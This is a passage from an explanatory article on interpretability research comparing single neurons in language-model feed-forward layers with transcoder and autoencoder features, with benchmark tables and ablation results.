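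The rise with model size is less meaningful than it looks, because the number of neurons in a layer grows from 6,912 to 21,504 while the number of features stays the same, which leaves more neurons to copy per feature. The averages for the second half also show no steady increase.

A transcoder may copy a neuron whether or not a person can make sense of it, because the layer's output is a sum over its neurons and copying the busiest ones is a good way to reproduce it. The copies are also inexact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fired only about a third as often as its neuron, counting the neuron as firing when it was among the 32 strongest. The copies may capture only the clearer part of what the neurons respond to. This might also help explain the low correlations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, since a feature that responds to only some of the inputs that activate a neuron would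 correlate weakly with it.

The copies seem to capture much of what the layer computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the layer's output and the transcoder's output respond to tiny changes in the input. In late layers, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, nearly the same for the copies alone, and about 0.05 for the other features.

They also replaced the feed-forward layers with only the strongest neurons on each token. The neurons did badly until they added a trained linear correction. With it, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones than they did with transcoders, even though the neurons reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. But this comparison favours the neurons, because the correction was trained directly for accurate predictions.

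### Whether features recur when training is repeated

If learned features reflect the model rather than how the transcoder was trained, a second transcoder should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues had compared features from two different language models, but Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random initialisation. They counted a feature as recurring if its input weights and output direction both had a close match in the other transcoder.

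| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Copies of neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Over 90% of the copies recurred in the smallest and largest transcoders, but only about 1% of the other features in the largest one recurred. Making the transcoder 30 times as wide only roughly doubled the number of recurring features, to about the number of neurons in the layer, counted by sign. Many of the features that did not recur had stayed close to their random starting weights.

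These transcoders keep a fixed number of features active on each token. JumpReLU transcoders instead give each feature its own learned threshold, and their results were very different. Of about 262,000 features, some 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were copies, so at least 54,000 recurred without being copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these. They also state that only the copies correspond reliably to something in the layer, which is too strong given this result, particularly since the Gemma transcoders in the earlier table use JumpReLU. A recurring feature could still be an artefact that the training method produces every time, but it can't be a result of the random starting weights.

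Arithmetic provides a causal test. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and switching them off lowers accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In one transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the stream, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing the 63 lowered it only to 75.2%, and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers conclude that the 24 are artefacts. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, so they seem to act as a backup, which can't be detected by removing only the 24.

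### Strong and weak activations

The case for reading neurons is much better when researchers look only at strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from across the range. The test is also fairly lenient, because a neuron with two unrelated triggers can still be easy to tell apart from a randomly chosen one.

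Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, applied benchmarks designed for autoencoders to neurons. In one version they used every activation, and in another they kept only the ten largest on each token and set the rest to zero. In one benchmark, a language model summarises what activates a unit and uses the summary to predict whether the unit fires on new text.

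| Units | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| Neurons, all activations | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |

The untrained model is the right baseline because its neurons have learned nothing. Keeping only the ten largest activations closes at least 90% of the gap between the untrained model's score and the autoencoder's, compared with 30% to 59% when all activations count. But those ten activations account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, while the autoencoder accounts for 70% and 59%. With only these activations kept, the neurons are almost as easy to describe as features, but the description covers much less of what the layer does.

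Other benchmarks are less informative. In a test of how well a few units predict properties such as sentiment, Gemma's ten-neuron version scored 0.768, below the untrained model's 0.798. Autoencoder features were clearly better at separating two traits that often occur together, such as gender and profession (0.170 against 0.045 in Gemma), but Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are unstable.

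One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind from Gemma by their ten strongest examples, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. The similarity in the paper's title is therefore partly that both are hard to interpret. Only 23 of the transcoder features were unclear, but most of the improvement came from features for simple things such as a word or punctuation mark.

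### Two-word phrases

Learned features have their clearest advantage in detecting narrow patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They trained probes to distinguish text containing each phrase from text containing only one of its words, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best single unit contained the phrase. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

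| | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one unit, first layer | 0.891 | 0.988 |
| Probe on eight units, first layer | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| Phrases found in the best unit's strongest example | 0.0% | 75.6% |

A single neuron can help recognise a phrase while responding even more strongly to something else. Eight neurons together contain almost as much information about the phrase as eight features. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found earlier, that three neurons in one layer jointly recognise "social security". The model can evidently detect such phrases, but a person has to examine several neurons at once to see this.

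Learned features are not always this good. In Qwen 3 4B, the best transcoder found 21.7% of the phrases, while one with a simpler training method found only 2.6%, although the two transcoders had similar probe scores. The neurons found 0.6%.

Having more neurons may help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Mixture-of-Experts model, has about 90,000 neurons per layer in the experts that its router chooses from, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Those 90,000 neurons picked out 20.1% of the phrases, while the 2,112 neurons per layer in the expert that processes every token picked out 0.9%. The router is another possible explanation for this difference, because it narrows the range of text that each neuron processes.

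Some later neurons need the same kind of combining. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". One of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained has a feature that activates only on "red". Its output direction is roughly

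0.68·n₁ + 0.38·n₂ + 0.15·n₃ + 0.09·n₄

where n₁ is the output direction of the red-and-transparent neuron, n₂ that of the colour neuron, and n₃ and n₄ those of two weaker neurons. The mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for n₁ alone. This is a single case, but it shows how a feature can make several ambiguous neurons readable. A widely used public transcoder had only copies of neurons at the same point, including the confusion between "red" and "transparent".

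### When a neuron can be read alone

Interpreting a single neuron works best in the second half of a model, on tokens where the neuron is among the few dozen strongest in its layer, and when its positive and negative activations are considered separately. In early layers, interpreting learned features or groups of neurons is usually safer. The exceptions are neurons that researchers have checked across all their activations, such as the token detectors in OPT.

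A neuron that stays moderately active throughout French text may rarely be among the strongest on any one token, so a rule that keeps only the top activations could miss it completely. For context neurons like this one, which respond to a language or another broad context, averaging the activation over a whole passage is more sensible.

The better unit also depends on the purpose. Neurons are a good default for finding out which parts of a model produced an answer, because they are the parts the model itself uses and they leave no reconstruction error to explain. Learned features are better for searching for a rare phrase or a narrow concept, ideally features that recur when researchers retrain the transcoder.

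Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against using transcoders for Mixture-of-Experts models for now. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. If each neuron is counted as two units, the layer has about as many units as a typical transcoder has features. The transcoder they trained on such a layer copied only about a quarter of the neurons. Their main results come from dense models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how readable the neurons are in the largest Mixture-of-Experts models.
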